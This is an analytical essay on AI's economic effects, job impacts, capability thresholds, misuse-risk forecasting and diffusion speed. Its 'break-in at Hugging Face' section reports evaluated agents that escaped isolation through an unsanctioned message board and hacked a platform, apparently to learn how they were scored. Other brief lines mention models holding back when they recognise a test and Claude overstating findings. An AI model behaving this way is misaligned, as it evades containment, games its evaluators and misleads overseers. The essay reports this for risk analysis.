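Software is where AI should have had its clearest effect by now, but even there bottlenecks can hide much of the gain. Suppose coding takes 36% of the effort behind a software release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and review stay the same, a team's releases rise by a factor of only

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

Programmers with AI may also write more code than they need. For example, if a firm tells its developers to double their output, they have a reason to split their work into smaller changes. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of how much useful software AI adds.

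National statistics show faster productivity growth in the industries closest to AI. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that output per worker in the American information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. But the sector's productivity has grown by 7.7% a year on average since 2010, so only about six percentage points of the latest growth are unusual.

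The sector has only 1.8% of American jobs, but its output per worker was about four times the national level in early 2024, which implies that it produces roughly 7% of GDP. Those six points of extra growth therefore add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. If AI caused a sixth of that, its effect in this sector alone would match the yearly gain in Acemoglu's forecast. AI may have caused less, because one year's figures are noisy and output per worker also rises when companies build more data centres for each employee.

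Carollo and colleagues are more cautious about the economy as a whole. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most of the transition is still to come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs likewise found no economy-wide link, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Hulten's theorem predicts this pattern when those uses make up a small share of GDP. A 30% gain in a use that accounts for 1% of GDP adds a one-time 0.3% to GDP, which is hard to detect among ordinary fluctuations.

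AI's economic effect is hard to measure partly because the American national accounts have no line for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis point out. They estimate the effect indirectly from industry data. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the evidence weakens when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

The most visible effect of AI on the American economy has come from building it. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in spending on data centres that has driven up the price of memory chips. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases raised headline inflation. These effects depend on how much investors expect people to use AI, and could have occurred even if AI had made no one more productive.

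### Jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

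Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

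Other studies are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market. The rate for recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

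Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one as a teacher or a sales assistant, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The graduate would still be worse off, and neither study measures by how much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that American government records show patterns by age and industry broadly similar to those in the payroll data. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a Stanford policy brief, concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, but that AI may be partly why new graduates face a tough job market.

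Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of the pattern in the payroll data. They studied industries rather than occupations, so the results aren't directly comparable. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups. On balance, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found has kept widening, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the effect is still very uncertain.

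### Why the same capability can create or destroy jobs

Suppose AI lets every worker in an occupation produce 25% more. Whether employers then need fewer workers depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists call this the *price elasticity of demand*, ε. If wages are the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by a factor of 1.25, sales rise by a factor of 1.25^ε, and employment changes by

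1.25^ε / 1.25 = 1.25^(ε − 1).

| Price elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | No change |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |

Payroll processing is probably near the top of this table, because a company needs to pay its staff only once a month, however cheap the processing becomes. Custom software may be near the bottom, since many small businesses want it but can't afford it. A capability test would give the same 25% in both cases.

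AI's effect on an occupation also depends on which tasks it takes over. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI. In their model, demand for an occupation's labour falls less if the exposure is concentrated in a few of its tasks. Workers can then move their time to the other tasks, as when a nurse with less paperwork spends more time with patients. They have no obvious task to move to if AI makes all their tasks a little faster.

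Autor argues that removing expertise from a job lets more people do it, which tends to hold down pay, while removing the routine parts can make the remaining expertise more valuable. Navigation software removed much of the expertise from driving a taxi, though ride-hailing still employs drivers. Accounting software took over supporting tasks and left the expert ones. Exposure scores would count both kinds of job as exposed.

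The kind of knowledge a job relies on may help explain why AI seems to affect young and experienced workers differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on *codified* knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which people pick up through practice. A model trained on text can replace much of what a new graduate knows and still leave an older colleague with more to do. Firms that stop hiring beginners may eventually run out of experienced workers, but it is too early for payroll data from 2026 to show that.

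### What the models could have predicted

A forecaster using Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 would have expected a productivity effect too small to see by 2026, which is roughly what Carollo and colleagues found. This isn't strong support for his ten-year figure, because two years of data can't distinguish his forecast from those of models with weak links or chains, which also imply small effects at first but allow for much larger ones later.

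Exposure scores predicted effects on jobs better than effects on productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ratings from 2023, so anyone could have listed the affected occupations in advance. But the ratings didn't indicate that the employment gap would open only for young workers, or that firms would cut hiring and leave pay alone. Someone who knew how companies usually shrink might have predicted the cut in hiring, because it is easier not to replace a worker who leaves than to dismiss one. Acemoglu's formula did not cover the boom in data centres, although a model that includes investment, such as GATE, could at least represent it.

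If forecasters had known how programmers spent their time, they could have estimated how much software releases would increase when coding got faster. The 36% used above is invented, but a survey of software teams in 2022 could have measured the true share. Similar surveys of lawyers or nurses would be cheap to run now.

The thresholds are harder to date. For chains, a forecaster would need to know how often a model completes several linked steps without a check, and how long people take to check the result. For coordination, researchers could give the same project to teams of one, ten and a hundred agents and measure output per agent. If output per agent stopped falling as teams grew, that would be an early warning of the sudden changes in Imas and colleagues' model, possibly before any effect appeared in payroll data.

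## From dangerous capability to actual harm

Economic change requires millions of people to work differently, but a serious attack may need only one competent group. AI developers can't wait for harm to appear in statistics before they add safeguards, so they act on test results. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator commits to stronger safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, according to Bengio and colleagues.

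### Thresholds in place of forecasts

Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below a capability threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

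Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with AI companies' thresholds, which limit capabilities and so only the source of the risk.

A capability threshold can stand in for a risk forecast only if several conditions hold. The test has to bring out everything the model can do. Models below the threshold have to be nearly harmless, and the danger has to rise with the measured capability. Other factors, such as the number of would-be attackers and the quality of defences, have to stay roughly the same until the next test. Safeguards have to work and be ready in time. A developer can allow for error by acting well before a model reaches the threshold, but *Open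 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies often leave no such margin.

The thresholds themselves have moved away from pure capability. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. No benchmark can settle whether a model meets this threshold, because the answer depends on how people perform with the model. Anthropic will also judge its threshold for automated AI research partly by impact, treating it as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. The company now also publishes risk reports, which consider capabilities, possible attacks and safeguards together to assess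 the overall risk.

### The forecast written out

A forecast of the harm that AI adds through deliberate misuse needs at least five numbers:

added harm = actors × chance that each tries × rise in the chance of success × harm per success − what defenders prevent

The values below are invented and describe no particular kind of attack:

| Term | Invented value | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
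| People or groups who might attack | 1,000 | Police and intelligence records |
| Chance that each tries in a given year | 1% | Police and intelligence records |
| Rise in the chance of success | From 1% to 3% | Capability evaluations and uplift trials |
| Harm per success | $500 million | Past incidents |
| Share that defenders prevent | Half | Defenders' records and exercises |

AI then leads to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. At $500 million each, these would cause $100 million of harm a year, but defenders prevent half of it, so the expected added harm is $50 million a year.

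Capability evaluations mainly inform the third row. They can give hints about the others, since a model that finds flaws in well-protected systems may let attackers choose richer targets. But we can't learn how many people want to attack by testing a model.

The formula is also too simple, because AI may change more than the chance of success. If attacks become easier, more people may try, and defenders can use AI too. With the same invented numbers:

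| Situation | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | $25 million |
| AI raises the chance of success to 3% | $75 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | $150 million |
| Defenders respond by preventing 80% instead of half | $60 million |

The model's test results could be identical in the last three rows, yet the harm AI adds ranges from $35 million to $125 million.

### What a failed test can rule out

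Because the terms are multiplied, the forecast harm is zero if any one of them is zero. A model that gives attackers no help adds no harm of this kind, however many attackers there are. A high score doesn't show that the harm will be large, since the other terms may still be tiny. A model's failure on a test of dangerous ability is therefore usually more informative than its success.

Suppose that one model in ten could really help an attacker. A written test detects 95% of these models, but 60% of the harmless ones also do well on it, because answering questions is easier than doing the work. If a model does badly, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to

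(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 1.4%.

If it does well, the chance rises only to 15%.

A low score is less reassuring if testers don't draw out the model's full ability. With weak prompts and poor tools, the test might flag only 60% of dangerous models, along with 40% of harmless ones. A model that isn't flagged would then have a 7% chance of being dangerous, about five times as high as when testers draw out its full ability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. The evaluation gap can mislead testers further if a model recognises the test and holds back.

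For several years, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, which was fairly clear evidence that they were safe. That evidence disappeared in 2025, when models began to beat experts on most of these benchmarks (METR, 2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without having shown that the models were dangerous.

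### When a few users are enough

Slow diffusion, which delays AI's economic effects, gives less protection against an attack that one group can carry out. Suppose that 100 groups want to misuse a model, that each would have a 1% chance of success, and that half of them obtain it in the first year, when only 1% of the public uses it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

If all 100 groups had the model, the chance would be 63%. Well over half of the eventual risk would therefore be present when only a tiny fraction of the eventual users had adopted the model.

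This result depends on the invented assumption that attackers adopt AI much faster than everyone else. That is plausible for some attackers, because they don't have to reorganise a business first, but they still face constraints such as equipment, money and the risk of arrest. Safeguards and restricted access can also slow attackers specifically.

Slow diffusion does limit the risk of accidents, because that risk grows as AI spreads. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI is increasing the number of people who attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly funded laboratories who lack safety training. Most of them mean no harm, so a formula that counts attackers leaves them out.

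### Biology: expert scores and novice hands

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar models could help novices do physical lab work.

Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, without guidance, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

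The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
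| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people out of 76 and four out of 77 actually finished, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. Superforecasters came closer but still expected AI to double the success rate. Only 17 virologists took part, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but the forecasters clearly overestimated how much AI would help.

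The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on some other measures. For example, 69% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

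Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so a forecaster relying on the computer-based result would have expected far more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

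One explanation is that laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to handle equipment.

Bad advice also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the assembly task. But only 29 had a plan that could have worked, because many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and a few had chosen the wrong method. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, so a lack of practical skill explained fewer of the failures than it had seemed to.

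If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. A trial with those models could find more uplift, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the 2025 result as a permanent limit.

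Researchers disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But in Active Site's study, about 94% of participants failed to complete three separate tasks in eight weeks, even with the laboratory and materials supplied. A real attacker would have to obtain both and connect all the steps, but might have years to practise.

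Trials also take much longer than a product launch. Setting this one up took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how useful the cheaper tests are. Meanwhile, developers are trying to make those tests more realistic. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model worked through a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. A simulation can test the model's plan but not whether a novice could carry it out.

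Even a trial that found a large effect would leave most of the forecast unsettled. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they saw the results. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, the median rose to only 0.7%. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success rate, a fivefold increase in that rate implies that only about a third of the original risk came from novices, since 1 + 4 × ⅓ ≈ 2.3, roughly the ratio of 0.7% to 0.3%. The rest would come from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

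### Cyberattacks: cheap failures and poor records

Cyberattackers can often fail many times with few consequences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best AI agent completed 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark based on flaws in real software. If an attacker had a 12.5% chance of breaking into each of 30 independent targets, the chance of breaking into at least one would be 98%. Low reliability, which holds back AI in ordinary business, may therefore be a weak barrier to cybercrime.

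People have used these abilities in recorded attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the technical work, although it sometimes overstated what it had found. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. A forecaster who expected such attacks because of the test results would have been right.

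The records are much less useful for measuring how much harm AI has added. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little, especially about their failures, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Undetected attacks go unreported, and AI companies can see only the misuse of their own products. Recorded losses may also rise for reasons other than AI, or stay flat because better defences have offset its effect.

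### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

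The usual risk formula would have put the risk of this incident at zero, because no human attacker was involved. A skills test could have shown that the agents were able to break into a system, but not that they would do so without permission. Their behavior also depended on their tendencies, how they worked together and how well OpenAI had contained them. Anthropic's current policy partly covers this with a separate threshold for systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage.

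The break-in is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when developers build it, because these agents did their damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents with a route to the outside world is already a kind of deployment. But then a developer can't safely wait for the test results before putting safeguards in place.

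OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Elections: persuasion in experiments and in campaigns

Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content. Conversations with AI may be even more persuasive. Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. When the chatbot argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political adverts tested in the two previous elections.

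Real campaigns have been much less persuasive. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that adverts and personal contact have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns often persuaded people early on, but the effect faded before election day.

Most of those experiments tested leaflets, phone calls and visits, so they don't show that chatbots would fail too. They do show why an effect measured straight after a conversation is a poor forecast of votes. Suppose that 10 million people vote, a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of them, it changes 4% of those people's minds, and a third of the changes last until election day. The campaign gains

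10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 2,700 votes,

or 0.03% of the total. These numbers are invented, and a persuasion experiment would help estimate only the 4%. If the other side ran an equally good chatbot, much of the gain would cancel out.

The result depends most on how many voters the assistant reaches. If 40% of voters discussed the election with one popular assistant that favoured a candidate, the same calculation would give about 53,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. The danger becomes large only when most voters are willing to have such conversations, so slow diffusion limits this harm much as it delays economic gains. Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the feared wave of election manipulation hasn't arrived is consistent with this, but it provides little evidence about elections in which many more people ask AI for political advice.

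### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

A few researchers have tried to estimate the whole chain from capability to harm. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts to estimate risk from benchmark results and concluded that benchmark designers should align their tests more closely with models of harm. Murray and colleagues went on to build nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by a powerful state.

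Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before. Suppose an attack has five steps, four with an 80% chance and one with a 5% chance. The overall chance is

0.8⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 2%.

If AI raises the four easy steps to 90%, the result is about 3.3%. If it raises the hard step to 50% and changes nothing else, the result is about 20%. A benchmark that covers the hard step is therefore more useful to a forecaster than several that cover the easy ones.

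For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated a range for how much each factor would change if AI could solve particular benchmark tasks. A computer repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses. For the other models, AI systems made the estimates instead of experts.

The estimated losses rose in seven of the nine models when attackers had the best AI of late 2025, and fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the narrow ranges of their estimates. None of the four factors was consistently the most important.

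The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But capability tests are also least informative about the quantities, so better benchmarks might not narrow the forecast much. For the model that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates, so it is hard to put much weight on the estimates for the other eight models.

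Ziosi and colleagues raise broader objections. A single figure can make a guess look precise. Data are sparse for rare disasters, and there is no relevant history for a loss of control over AI. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express on the same scale as financial losses. The cyber models also leave out any new response by defenders. In the invented forecast above, including such a response changed the result by more than half. Murray and colleagues accept much of this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

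Murray and colleagues still have a good case for publishing the numbers. Two experts who both expect a "significant" increase in risk may mean very different things, and neither can easily be proved wrong. In their method paper, they give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses barely move, its builders can look for the faulty assumption. With records as incomplete as those for cyberattacks, this check might catch a tenfold error but would probably miss a twofold one.

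## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

The timing of AI's economic gains and many of its risks depends on how fast people adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did for steam and electricity. Their opponents expect it to be faster for five main reasons, each of which would remove a different cause of delay. AI software reaches users over existing networks, its price falls fast, and investors are spending heavily on it. AI can also help install itself, and a capable enough AI agent could take over a person's job without the firm having to reorganize.

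### Networks, prices and investment

A factory owner in 1900 who wanted cheap electricity had to wait for a power company to build a large station and run lines to the factory. Anyone with a phone can use a new AI model the day it is released. The first premise is therefore sound, and AI avoids a delay that American factories faced until about 1914–17. AT&T's delay had a different cause, since the company already owned its network and still needed six decades to convert it to automatic switching.

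Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removed one step, but they think it made diffusion only "slightly faster". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Netflix and others. Social networks such as Instagram are of little use until your friends join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT's growth also slowed after that. It apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users, whereas at its initial pace it would have reached 700 million. Growth later picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

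The evidence on price is mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the cost of running several models on the same set of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at $3.26 per task, while the company's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about $0.74. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra's score at $1.99 per task with a launch discount, but would cost $3.98 at its standard price.

Price was hardly a barrier to ordinary chatbot use, but it matters much more for agents that work all day. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Few employers would pay that. If the price of the same work fell by three-quarters every year (a hypothetical rate), it would take almost three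 years to fall from $2,400 to $50 a day.

Fast progress can also lead buyers to wait, as it did with tractors. AI customers mostly rent models, so they have no resale value to lose, but they can waste what they spend on fitting a model into their systems if the next model makes that work unnecessary.

The leading AI companies have plenty of money. Their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate when Todd (2026) added up the figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Developers can spend this money on computing power and better models, which shortens the delay caused by immature technology. Money does less to shorten delays with other causes, since AT&T also had plenty of capital.

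### Software that helps with its own adoption

AT&T had to adapt its whole business to automatic switches and teach its customers to dial. An AI agent can help with its own adoption by writing much of the software that connects it to a firm's systems and answering employees' questions as they learn to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that developers still have to write a lot of code by hand around any model. A social network's recommendation system, for example, can include about a million lines of such code. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that events have already refuted this. She says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

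She is probably right about code, but installing AI also involves people. OpenAI employs "Forward Deployed Engineers" who visit customers such as the tractor maker John Deere and work directly with farmers on things like pesticide recommendations. The company evidently doesn't think its models can do all of this on their own yet.

Suppose a hospital needs six months to connect an AI system to its records, six months to train staff, and a year to agree contracts, complete legal review and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If AI makes the first two steps four times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 15. If it makes them instant, the total is still 12. Saving nine months at every hospital would noticeably speed up AI's spread, but it wouldn't shorten a process that takes decades to one that takes months.

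### An agent in a worker's place

The fifth premise matters most, because reorganisation accounted for so much of the historical delay. Factories could install an electric motor quickly, but the big gains came only after they changed their layout. Replacing a worker with an AI agent could save a firm much more than installing a motor did, even without reorganisation, because most firms spend far more on wages than on fuel for power.

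AT&T's history suggests that employers could adopt AI agents without much redesign if the agents could do whole jobs, including the unwritten parts. Strowger's machine could connect calls but not do the operators' other work, such as billing, so AT&T had to redesign all of that. A machine that could do the whole job could have worked at the old switchboard. An employer whose agent does 90% of a job would still have to redesign how the rest gets done.

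No public model had clearly reached that point by late 2026. Epoch AI tried six on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it would set for an employee. The premise is therefore a prediction about future systems, so slow adoption of today's models is only weak evidence against it.

Even an AI that could fully substitute for a human worker would face some obstacles to adoption. A bank can give a new employee a password and take them to court if they misuse it. Before giving an AI agent the same access, the bank has to decide who is responsible for what the agent does.

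### Limits outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models can't remove limits set by law, institutions and habits. They also argue that several earlier waves of computing have already sped up the parts of office work that were easy to speed up. Whatever is still slow tends to be slow for some other reason, often regulation, so the steps AI speeds up usually aren't the ones that delay the result. An architect might draw plans in a day instead of a month, for example, and then wait just as long for planning permission.

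Adoption figures can hide how little people use AI for high-stakes tasks. Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but that includes software that types up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, so those percentages are out of date, but people may well still start with low-stakes tasks.

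The argument for slow adoption is strongest where a professional needs a licence or the work involves physical things. It is weaker in fields like translation or graphic design, where customers can switch to a new firm that has no old routines to change. Better models can also weaken legal barriers, because rules change in response to what a technology can do. Utah, for example, would not have let an AI system renew prescriptions if no system had been able to do it safely.

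### The critics' answers

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Each side thinks the other has misidentified what they disagree about. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, a central point of dispute, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it. They answer that they left it out because it wouldn't affect the external limits.

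They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting things like elections, or beat people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that good teams with simple tools are already near that limit. Alexander replies that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate political forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near any limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability.

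This dispute matters to how fast AI spreads because the better AI's judgement is, the more an institution loses by keeping people in charge. If AI's judgement is only slightly better than a good team's, a bank that requires human approval loses little. If it is much better, rivals that drop the requirement will take the bank's customers, and regulators will come under pressure to allow decisions without human approval.

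Oliviahelens cites chess as a warning. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat the best computer alone, but she says the person had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. She responds that speed does not explain AI's success at predicting protein structures or proving theorems. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis considerably strengthens the theorem-proving example, though a mathematician was still guiding Claude. Neither predicting protein structures nor proving theorems involves the kind of decision that institutions reserve for people.

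She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", but says that slow institutions are evidence about institutions rather than about AI. She objects to comparing AI with electricity and the personal computer, and would compare it instead with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. But people could use those without their employer changing anything, so they are a better guide to private use of AI than to its use at work.

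### How fast AI has spread so far

If we count users, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in the St. Louis Fed column *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, compare the three at the same age:

| Technology | Start | American adults using it three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | 20% |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | 30% |
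| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 55% |

The starting dates don't explain AI's lead, because people could buy personal computers before 1981, and counting from an earlier date would make their adoption look even slower.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures ignore hours of use, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot. In August 2024, AI use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If 20% of workers used a computer in 1984, each would have needed to use it for one to seven hours of a 40-hour week to match that share. Many typists and bookkeepers with a computer must have used it for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that the computer spread faster when measured by hours of use, but they give no figures for those hours in the 1980s.

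Hours are also becoming a worse measure of how much people use AI. If an agent works for three hours while its user is in a meeting, a survey may record only the two minutes the user spent writing the request. Oliviahelens adds that surveys of adults leave out the use of AI that companies build into their own software.

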